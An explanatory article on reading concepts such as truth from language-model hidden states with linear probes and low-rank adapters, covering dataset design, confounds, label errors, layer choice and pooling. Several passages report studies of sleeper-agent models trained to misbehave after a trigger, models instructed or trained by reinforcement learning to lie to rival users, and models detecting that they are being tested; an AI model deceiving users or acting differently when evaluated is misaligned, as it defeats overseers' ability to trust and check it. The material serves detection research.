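# Reading concepts from language model hidden states with linear probes and low-rank adapters

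## Hidden states, linear probes and low-rank adapters

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. To make a prediction, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states, which carry information about the text that the model's output may never show. Researchers read that information with small trained devices called readouts. They collect texts with a known property, such as statements they have labelled true or false, run the model on each text, save the hidden states, and train a classifier to predict the label from the hidden states alone. The simplest readout, the linear probe, computes a weighted sum of these numbers and leaves the model unchanged. Other readouts also make a small trainable change to the model's weights, usually through a low-rank adapter.

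### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters of English per token for the Llama 3 models, so "Madrid is in Spain" is about five tokens. The model then looks up a starting vector (a list of d numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

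Nearly all current language models have the transformer design, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's position to another. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there. If h_ℓ stands for one token's vector after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

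h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (MLP output of layer ℓ).

The vector after layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum into a score for every possible next token.

A hidden state is the vector that the residual stream holds for one token after one layer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers and hidden states of dimension d = 4,096. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same figures for a more recent open model with 7 billion parameters. In either model, a five-token statement produces 160 hidden states, or 655,360 numbers. A linear probe typically takes one of the 160 as its input.

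The choice of token matters because attention in these models runs only backwards. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The states at "Madrid" are therefore the same in "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is in Peru", and no readout there could tell the true statement from the false one. The states first differ at the name of the country.

Single coordinates of a hidden state usually have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. Coordinate 1,207 would then hold a different number for every text. A readout therefore has to use combinations of coordinates, which correspond to directions in the 4,096-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues also note that what a layer adds to the stream stays there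 unless a later layer removes it, which gives some reason to expect a concept readable at one layer to remain readable at the next few.

### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of d weights, b is the constant, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. With d = 4,096, the probe has 4,097 trainable numbers, compared with about 8 billion in the model. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for true statements and low for false ones, while the model's weights stay fixed. If the probe also predicts the label on examples held out of training, the concept is linearly decodable from that layer and token.

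Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of hidden states. The product w·h is how far h extends along the arrow, multiplied by the arrow's length. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a flat boundary at right angles to the arrow, where the probe gives p = 0.5. Dividing w·h + b by the length of w gives the signed distance of h from the boundary, which is positive on the "true" side, where p is above 0.5, and negative on the "false" side.

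For example, in two dimensions, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The hidden state (2, 1) has a score of 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, which gives p ≈ 0.73. The state (6, −2) is far from (2, 1) but has the same score, 3.6 − 1.6 − 1 = 1, because the difference between the two states is perpendicular to w. A linear probe detects only differences along w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, hidden states can therefore vary in the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to w without changing p.

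Researchers can relax the restriction by replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, teaching material from an interpretability research group, recommends starting with the linear version. A nonlinear probe can detect patterns that no flat boundary separates, but it overfits more easily and is harder to inspect. It may also compute the label from other information in the hidden state, in which case its success reveals little about how the model represents the concept.

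### Concepts as directions

Nothing in the definition of a probe guarantees that a useful w exists. The usual explanation for why one so often does is the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count among the unproven core hypotheses of their field. According to the hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction φ in the space of hidden states. The product φ·h then measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the hidden state shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. In its strong version the hypothesis covers all concepts, so that a hidden state is approximately a sum

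h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which each α is the strength of one concept in the given text. The weak version covers only some concepts.

Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in the success of linear probes across many models and concepts, and in experiments that changed a model's behaviour in the intended way by adding a single direction to its hidden states. They cite two kinds of evidence against the strong version: representations shared across several interacting subspaces, and algorithms inside models that depend on nonlinear steps. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

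A successful probe is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may seem. The probe only needs a direction that separates the two labels in its dataset, while the hypothesis also predicts what happens when someone moves the hidden state along that direction. A failed probe does little to show that the model lacks the concept, because the model may represent it in a form that no single direction captures.

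A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model can plausibly use many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models assign concepts to directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If so, a measurement along the direction for truth will also pick up small contributions from other concepts whose directions overlap with it.

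### The low-rank adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the low-rank adapter at Microsoft as a cheap substitute for retraining a whole model. Most of a transformer's computation consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. Where the original model multiplies an input x by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies it by

W + (α/r)BA.

W keeps its original values, and training changes only A and B. The matrix A has r rows and B has r columns, where r, the rank, is a small number such as 4 or 8. A reduces the input to r weighted sums, and B turns those sums into a correction to the output. The constant α scales this correction and is unrelated to the concept strengths above. The correction can respond to the input along only r independent directions and can shift the output along only r independent directions.

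A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Hu and colleagues initially fill A with random values and B with zeros, so training starts from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and d = 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt the model to a new task. With rank 4, and adapters on two of the four kinds of attention matrix, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They tested ordinary tasks such as classifying sentences and summarising conversations, so their results show how little a model needs to change to do a new task, but are not direct evidence of what its hidden states contain.

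A linear probe measures the hidden states of an unchanged language model. An adapter changes the computation that produces the hidden states, so a classifier placed after it measures the states of an altered model.

If a probe on the unaltered model separates true from false statements, the information was available in the model's ordinary states. If the separation appears only after adapter training, the adapter may have moved the information to where the probe could read it, or may have helped to compute it. Researchers use adapters to read concepts in two main ways. An adapter probe is a linear probe trained together with low-rank adapters in the layers before it. A question-answering adapter makes a language model answer questions in plain words about hidden states that researchers insert into its input. The model that produced those states is called the target model.

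### Accuracy, AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate

Accuracy is the share of examples that a readout classifies correctly at a fixed threshold, usually p = 0.5. It works well on a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, but it is misleading when one label is rare. If one answer in a hundred is deceptive, a readout that labels every answer as honest is 99 per cent accurate.

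AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in seven of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is four out of six. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe can have a perfect AUROC on a set of statements and still classify them all as true, if all its scores are above 0.5.

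A readout used as an alarm needs a threshold, and the need to limit false alarms usually determines how low that threshold can be. Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures how well the readout detects positives under this constraint. If the threshold is set so that, say, 1 per cent of negative examples exceed it, recall is the share of positive examples that exceed it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and a readout has a recall of 60 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It flags 60 deceptive answers and 99 honest ones, so more than half of the alarms are false.

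A readout with a high AUROC can still be unusable as an alarm. For example, if a readout scores 5 per cent of honest answers above every deceptive answer and the other 95 per cent below every deceptive answer, its AUROC is 0.95. But its recall at a false positive rate of 1 per cent is zero, because any threshold that flags at most 1 per cent of honest answers also misses every deceptive answer.

### From image classifiers to deception

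*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) did much to establish this sense of the word "probe". Working with image classifiers, Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's output without letting these probes influence the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into categories, the probes' error rate on validation images was 0.99 at the raw input and 0.94 after the first block of layers. It then fell at almost every block, reaching 0.31 after the sixteenth.

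The probes did better in deeper layers, even though a layer computes its output from its input and so cannot add information about the photograph. According to Alain and Bengio, the layers rearrange the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe's accuracy thus measures how accessible a property is at some point in the network, not how much information is there. Raw scores call for caution, because random transformations can also make a label easier to read. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers of an untrained network with random weights.

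Researchers in natural language processing had started similar work a little earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. A 2016 study then looked for syntax in the hidden states of a translation system. Over the next few years, many papers tested whether properties such as part of speech, tense and sentence length could be read from various models. Authors often took a high score to mean that the model had learned the property, and a low score to mean that it had not.

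Belinkov criticizes those inferences in a survey. A probing score depends on the classifier and the labelled data as well as on the model and its training data, and a score of 87.8 means little without a baseline, such as guessing the most common label, using simpler word vectors, or probing the same model with random weights. Other researchers had proposed control tasks, which replace the real labels with arbitrary ones to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Belinkov's main objection is that researchers train the model and the probe separately, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's success to the model's own predictions. Belinkov concludes that claims about the absolute quality of a representation are hard to defend, while relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another, are easier to defend.

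Since then, interest has moved from grammar to whether a statement is true, whether the model is deceiving its user, and whether it is hallucinating, or making things up, all of which affect whether people can trust the model. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and others (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt, and to misbehave after it. MacDiarmid and the others averaged the hidden states for prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?", did the same for prompts in which it answers "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separated triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC above 99 per cent, although none of the prompts used to compute it contained the trigger or the bad behaviour.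 The researchers suggest that the trigger shifts the hidden states so far that many directions would have separated the two groups. Their result doesn't establish whether deception that nobody trained into a model would shift the hidden states as far.

### Four claims

Suppose a readout for truth reaches an AUROC of 0.95. Its developers may cite that number to support any of four claims.

1. The label can be predicted. On held-out statements of the same kind, the readout tells true from false better than chance.
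2. The readout responds to the concept itself and not to a correlate. A confound is a property that varies with the label in the data and could explain the readout's success. Bau Lab gives the example of a probe for mentions of France that in fact detects "Paris", because most of the examples about France contain both words.
3. The readout holds on new kinds of input. A probe trained on statements about cities and countries would also have to work on, say, sums, negated sentences or a model's answers in conversation.
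4. The model uses what the readout finds. Bau Lab's illustration is the number of vowels in a sentence, which a probe might predict very well and which the model probably never uses for anything. To test this claim researchers have to intervene, for example by ablation, which removes a direction from the hidden states while the model runs.

Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, and how many of them someone needs depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent probe by arguing that a safety filter has to detect bad behaviour but doesn't have to explain it. The fourth claim is therefore unnecessary for that use. In the same survey, they warn against assessing a model's safety on probing results.

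## Building the labelled examples

A probe is fitted to hidden states and a column of labels, and the fitting procedure has no other information about what the labels mean. If every true statement in a set is short and every false one is long, labelling the statements "short" and "long" would give exactly the same weights as labelling them "true" and "false". A larger set of the same kind does not help, and neither does a held-out set drawn in the same way, because truth and length coincide there too. A readout can therefore be interpreted as the intended concept rather than a rival only if the examples include cases where the two would give different labels.

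### True and false statements about cities

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built a collection of simple factual statements that later work has reused. Its best example is a set built on the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". They started from a public list of world cities, kept those with more than 500,000 inhabitants, and dropped city-states and cities that share a name. For each remaining city they wrote one true and one false statement, which gave 1,496 statements in all.

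Marks and Tegmark drew the country in each false statement with a probability equal to that country's share of the true statements, so "China" ends about as many false statements as true ones. Many of the world's large cities are in China, so if every country had been equally likely to appear in a false statement, a statement ending in "China" would nearly always be true, and a probe could do well just by detecting that word.

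Plausibility is harder to rule out as an explanation. A language model gives every text a probability, and true sentences tend to be more likely than false ones. In the city statements, truth and the log probability from Llama-2-70B, the largest model in the study, correlate at 0.85. Marks and Tegmark made a second set by inserting "not" into each sentence, and in that set the correlation is −0.63. For example, the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". They also fitted probes to non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, so plausibility alone does not explain the results of their truth probes.

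The collection does not rule out other explanations of what a probe detects. All the statements are uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". A probe fitted to these statements could just as well be detecting common belief, and no score on the same data would show which of the two it detects.

### Labels about the world and labels about the model

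The label "this statement is true" describes the world. A researcher can check a statement about geography in an atlas, without running a model, and use the same labelled statements for every model. If a probe predicts the label on held-out statements, the hidden states carry information about whether the statements are true, but not necessarily about what the model will answer when asked. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned where a small town is. The label is then correct, but the hidden states don't contain the fact for the probe to read. Marks and Tegmark chose easy facts partly for this reason.

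Studies of hallucination need labels that describe the model, such as whether it will answer a question correctly. Researchers obtain these labels by asking the model the question and grading its answer, so the labels differ between models. A probe that predicts them may be responding to how obscure the question is, and its success would not show that it can check a statement someone else wrote.

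A third kind of label, "the model was told to lie", describes the prompt. Marks and Tegmark give the example of a prompt that asks for a wrong answer about which country Paris is in, followed by "Paris is in Egypt". The statement is false, but the model has done what the user wanted. They leave such texts out of their data. Work on deception often relies on them, because the researcher who writes the instruction already knows the label.

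How good a substitute the instruction is for actual lying depends on how often the model obeys. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, gives a formula for it. Let half the examples carry an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, in situations where the deceptive instruction really does ask for a lie. If the model lies at rate d_honest under the first and d_deceptive under the second, then "told to lie" agrees with "lied" on a share of examples equal to

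½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

In a simple game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8 per cent of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8 per cent when instructed to deceive, so its behaviour matched the instruction 78.5 per cent of the time on average. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so no analysis of its examples could tell a lie detector from an instruction detector.

Some researchers replace the model's own answer to each instruction with a prepared reply. Jayabahu tried this with replies that made no claim about the fact in question, so the data contained no lies. The probes still separated honest from deceptive instructions with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000. A high score at detecting instructions to lie therefore doesn't show that the model lied.

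### Contrast pairs

To keep a probe from learning some other property instead of the concept, researchers usually write examples in pairs that differ only in the concept. "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is in Peru" share a city, a template and a length, but only the first is true. More abstract concepts can't be changed by swapping a single word, and researchers increasingly have a language model write the pairs.

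Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built labelled examples for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template, one instance of GPT-4o wrote a passage of the same structure in which the concept was present, and another wrote one in which it was absent. They changed the setting (sport, politics, music and so on) every five examples. Because the writer models did not always follow the prompt, a third prompted model relabelled everything. They revised this third model's prompt until its labels agreed with human labels on more than 90 per cent of at least 360 examples, and then kept only the pairs whose two passages received opposite labels. The ambition set has 11,854 examples.

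Discarding the other pairs keeps sentence structure balanced between the labels but not vocabulary, and a probe can learn any differences that remain within the pairs. In the pair that Abdelwahab and colleagues print, the ambitious speaker aims "to reach a million followers this year", while the other needs "the followers to see this". The first sentence contains a number and a deadline as well as an ambition. If that is common across the set, a probe that detects plans with numbers in them would also do well. Checking this would require a classifier given only the words.

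### Crossing truth with negation

If researchers can name a nuisance property in advance, they can vary it deliberately, which is better than matching. In a crossed design, every combination of concept value and nuisance value occurs equally often. The simplest case has two values of each, giving four cells. For example, let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one.

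| | Affirmative (p = +1) | Negated (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **True (τ = +1)** | Madrid is in Spain. τp = +1 | Madrid is not in Peru. τp = −1 |
| **False (τ = −1)** | Madrid is in Peru. τp = −1 | Madrid is not in Spain. τp = +1 |

In this table, the product τp, "truth times polarity", is +1 whenever the sentence mentions Madrid together with Spain, whether it affirms or denies the link between them. The labels τ and τp are identical for affirmative sentences and opposite for negated ones, so training only on affirmative sentences can't determine which of the two a probe learns. A probe that had learned τp would classify every affirmative sentence correctly but get every negated sentence wrong, with an AUROC of 0 on the negated sentences.

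Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that an earlier truth classifier, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why by approximating each hidden state as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average hidden state for the dataset the statement comes from, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a polarity-sensitive one. They estimate both directions by least squares from affirmative and negated statements together. It follows from the formula that a linear probe with weights w scores true statements above false ones by

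2(w·t_G + w·t_P) on affirmative sentences, and 2(w·t_G − w·t_P) on negated ones.

Training on affirmative sentences can make the sum w·t_G + w·t_P large but does not constrain the difference w·t_G − w·t_P. If w·t_G is 1 and w·t_P is 1.5, the gap is 5 on affirmative sentences and −1 on negated ones, so the probe falls below chance on negated sentences. If the two products are equal, the probe is at chance on them. Adding negated sentences to the training data penalizes any weight on t_P.

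Bürger and his co-authors tested this on the chat version of Llama 3 8B with six topics, including the city statements, Spanish translations and the chemical symbols of elements. They estimated the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Along t_G, true and false statements separated with AUROCs close to 1 for both polarities. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected from the table.

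The choice of data mattered more here than the fitting method. On held-out topics, the method that Bürger and colleagues designed around the two directions reached 93.9 per cent accuracy, and ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements reached 94.6. They found a similar pair of directions in five other models. They claim only that the truth-related part of the hidden states has at least two dimensions, and there are signs of more. After they removed both directions from the training data, a probe trained on affirmative and negated city statements no longer worked on other topics, but one also trained on sentences joined by "and" or "or" did work on such sentences.

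### Truth and the prescribed answer

The same ambiguity arises when researchers fit a truth probe on examples where a model is honest and then use it to catch the model lying. In the honest examples, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for. Jayabahu calls such complete agreement between two candidate labels "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a small game. The prompt contains a secret bit, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by predicting the letter.

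On ally trials, "the bit is 1" and "the prescribed answer is 1" have the same labels, so fitting a probe to either gives the same weights. On rival trials the labels are opposites. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to one on these trials. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. A probe fitted to the final layer on ally trials then had an AUROC on rival trials of 0.006 for truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer, averaged over three training runs. Someone who thought of it only as a truth probe might conclude from the 0.006 that the model had learned to hide the truth.

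A probe fitted to the true bit on ally and rival trials together reached 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they still contained the information. The comparison is not quite fair, because the mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally probe had about 350. The mixed probe also needs labelled examples of the model lying, which someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may not have. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a mixed probe did reach 1.000 in the later layers, but Jayabahu never got a model to lie reliably in that version.

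When two concepts have identical labels in the training examples, a probe may learn either one. Two models had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, yet their ally-trained probes still tracked the truth on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In a simpler version of the game, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were fitted under different wordings of the instructions. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials that used the first probe's wording, but on the same rival trials they scored 0.080 and 0.986, a difference that validation on ally trials could not have revealed.

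### Splits that keep groups together

Crossing works only for properties that researchers have thought of. For the rest, they depend on how they split the examples into training and test sets. A random split puts statements about the same city, or from the same template or source document, in both sets, so the test partly repeats the training data. A grouped split assigns each topic, template or source entirely to one set. At a minimum, both members of a contrast pair should be in the same set.

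A random split can hide a probe's failure to generalise across topics. After Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the hidden states, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on the other topics. They infer that some features correlate with truth only within a topic. A probe that relied on such features would have scored well on a random split of the city data. Holding out a topic also exposed a problem with the threshold. The AUROC along t_G was 1.0 for the city statements, but a classifier with a threshold learned from the other topics misclassified about 200 of them, all false statements that it labelled true.

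Jayabahu's probes for honest and deceptive instructions had AUROCs of 0.989 or more when the data was split at random. The AUROCs dropped to between 0.66 and 0.95 when whole episodes and instruction wordings were held out of the training set. Part of the drop may have occurred because holding them out also left fewer examples and only three wordings to train on.

When statements are grouped by topic, a dataset with many statements can still be small. The 1,496 city statements cover a single topic, and Bürger and colleagues have six topics in total, which gives them six data points for testing whether a probe works on new topics.

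### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Prompt wording is a nuisance property, and most studies use only one wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines how this affects research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The standard method, also used for the sleeper-agent probe, computes a direction as the difference between two averages, here one for prompts that announce an evaluation and one for prompts that describe ordinary use. Researchers score the direction by how well it separates a fixed set of 400 test items, and they have compared these scores across models. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size.

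Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and crossed them to get 36 combinations. The task text inside each framing was byte-identical. The score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Across four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 for one combination and −0.82 for another. Both combinations used the same evaluation framing, about a trial under human supervision. The ordinary-use framing described an agent partway through a job for a user in the first combination and a private everyday chat in the second. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative, and the results of both earlier studies lie within their range.

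Correlations over four models are fragile, and the −0.82 depends a good deal on the smallest model, which scored 0.242 while the other three scored between 0.186 and 0.188. But the slopes are not just noise, because when Noël split the test items in half and computed every slope on each half, the two sets correlated at 0.78. Two further model families also produced trends in both directions.

The directions also differed. Noël compared them by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first figure is so high partly because identical task text largely cancels in the subtraction. What remains is every difference between the two framings, and the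 announcement of a test is only one of them.

To work out what would fix the measurement, Noël uses a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between models. With k framings and n blocks of test items it is

σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)),

where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw and σ²_mi measure how far the ranking of models changes with the framing and with the items, and σ²_res is the remainder. The framing term is about 13 times the item term. A design with one framing and one block of items has a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited framings to 0.541. These estimates rest on only four models, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the other two model families agree that the framing term is the larger one.

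The claim in Noël's single-author preprint is about the estimator, not about whether models represent being tested. Even if a model had a perfectly stable representation of being tested, its score from any one pair of framings would be weak evidence of how it compares with other models. Researchers commonly use the same subtraction of averages for truthfulness and refusal, usually with wording that one research group chose once.

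### Errors in the labels

Even a well-designed set contains wrong labels, and they put a ceiling on the score. Suppose the two labels are equally common and a share ε of the test labels is wrong at random. Then a readout whose real accuracy or AUROC is s will appear to score

0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(s − 0.5).

If one test label in ten is wrong, a perfect readout scores 0.90, and a readout with a true score of 0.95 scores 0.86. Errors in the training labels do less harm if they are random, because they partly average out over many examples.

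Systematic errors are worse, since a probe can learn them. If a labelling model marks every sentence containing "goal" as ambitious, a probe that does the same will agree with the labels more often than a probe for ambition would. If one label in ten is wrong, a probe that scores 0.97 on those labels may have learned the errors. The instruction labels for Llama-3.1-8B are an extreme case. A flawless lie detector would match them 78.5 per cent of the time, while a probe that only recognized the instruction would match them every time, so choosing by score would select the wrong probe.

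Abdelwahab and colleagues keep a pair only if its two passages receive different labels, which removes some errors. If the writer models always followed their prompts and the labelling model erred independently on 10 per cent of passages, a single error would give both passages the same label, and the pair would be dropped. The only mislabelled pairs left would be those with two errors, about 1 in 80 of the pairs kept. But when both passages express ambition, the filter keeps the pair only if the labelling model gets exactly one of them wrong. Only rechecking the remaining pairs by hand would show how many such mistakes there are.

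Realistic lies can be hard to label. Bürger and colleagues had Llama 3 8B play roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and the first author sorted 208 replies by hand. Their main result, 94 per cent accuracy, covers the 104 replies that were unambiguously true or false. Their classifier was right on 91 per cent of the unambiguous lies and 59 per cent of 18 ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous lie, the agent admitted to "a minor issue with termites about a year ago". Whether the classifier or the label is wrong in such a case is partly a matter of opinion. A further 63 replies were too unclear or too far off the subject to label. Leaving such replies out makes the score easier to interpret, but someone monitoring a deployed model would have to deal with them.

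## Choosing a layer and token position and fitting a linear probe

Once the examples have labels and a grouped split, a researcher usually runs the model on every text and saves its hidden states, then chooses a layer and a token (or a way of pooling several tokens), puts the coordinates on a common scale, and fits the probe's weights on the training set. The researcher compares options, such as different layers, on a validation set held out from training, and uses the test set only once, at the end. Most of these steps allow more than one reasonable choice, and the choices affect both the direction the probe finds and its score.

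### Saving the states and choosing a layer

A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, so researchers can run each text through the model once, save the hidden states, and fit as many probes to them as they like. For the 1,496 city statements, saving one token's states at all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model means storing 196 million numbers, which take up about 390 megabytes at two bytes each. Programs usually process texts in batches and pad the shorter ones with filler tokens, so it is worth checking that the "last token" is the end of the statement and not filler.

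No layer is best for every concept, but the middle and later layers usually do well. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, probed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and got roughly the best results 75 per cent of the way through the model. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, predicted whether Qwen3 models had answered questions wrongly. When they read the states after the answer, the median best layer was 25 of 36 in one model and 57 of 64 in a larger one. The best layer also varied with the type of question. It was 68 per cent of the way through the model for trivia and 89 per cent for medical exams.

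Some properties can be read from much earlier layers. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to find claims in a model's output that its source text did not support. They fitted a separate probe after the attention part and after the MLP part of every layer. The probes reached 95 per cent of their peak performance as early as layer 4.

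Marks and Tegmark chose a layer by measuring how hidden states affect the model's output, rather than by comparing probe scores. They gave Llama-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a verdict. They then copied in hidden states, one at a time, from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". If a copied state shifts the verdict from false towards true, it carries information that affects the verdict. The states with a large effect formed three groups: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the position where the model gives its verdict. Marks and Tegmark chose the group at the end of the statement, which probably summarises the whole sentence, and used its last layer, layer 15.

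### Why the test set must not choose the layer

Most researchers instead fit a probe at every layer and keep the best one. If they choose it by its accuracy on the test set, that accuracy is too high, because the layer scored best partly by chance. Suppose the probes at all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the test set has 200 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 86 per cent on average. The real inflation is smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and their probes make similar mistakes. But researchers usually vary other settings too. With four ways of pooling and ten penalty strengths, there are 1,280 combinations, and the best of 1,280 independent scores would average about 89 per cent.

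Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They tested whether probes fitted to these features beat probes fitted to the hidden states themselves on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they tried ten settings of every method, used AUROC on validation data to choose the best setting for each method and then the best method, and reported only the chosen method's AUROC on the test set. They point out that choosing the best of many autoencoders by test score could have made the autoencoders look better than the alternatives when they were not.

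Validation scores are a good basis for choosing a probe only if the validation set resembles the data the probe will be used on. When Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels or tested on a different kind of text, they compared two methods fixed in advance instead of choosing by validation score. For a truth probe that has to work on new topics, the grouped split should therefore apply to the validation set too, so that its topics are absent from the training data.

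### Pooling the tokens

The last token is the natural choice for a short statement, because its hidden state is the only one that can depend on the whole text. But that state also reflects the token itself. When Marks and Tegmark used the hidden state at the last word of each statement instead of at the full stop, the main differences between states sometimes reflected the word, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Kantamneni and colleagues found a worse case in a set of human and ChatGPT texts. The ChatGPT texts ended more often in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a last-token probe could do well by detecting the final character. Ending every text with the same token removes this particular clue.

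For longer texts, researchers often combine the tokens. The four common methods give a text of T tokens the following scores.

| Pooling | Score |
|---|---|
| Last token | w·h_T + b |
| Mean | w·(h_1 + … + h_T)/T + b |
| Maximum | the largest of w·h_1 + b, …, w·h_T + b |
| Attention | a_1(w·h_1) + … + a_T(w·h_T) + b |

In attention pooling, a second trained vector q decides how much each token counts:

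a_t = exp(q·h_t) / [exp(q·h_1) + … + exp(q·h_T)].

The weights a_t are positive and add up to one. If q is zero, all tokens count equally and the result is mean pooling. Training can then move q towards whatever distinguishes the informative tokens. Learning q adds another 4,096 parameters.

Mean pooling does better than last-token pooling in some comparisons and worse in others. In a blog post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reports that mean pooling generally won on eleven datasets of news articles, bank queries and similar texts, while last-token pooling generally won on a second collection. Attention pooling with eight separate q vectors roughly matched the better of the two on each collection. However, EleutherAI trained the attention probes with a different optimisation algorithm, and the choice of algorithm also affected how well the mean probes did, so small differences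 between pooling methods may come from the training. Tillman and Mossing found that mean pooling did substantially worse than last-token pooling.

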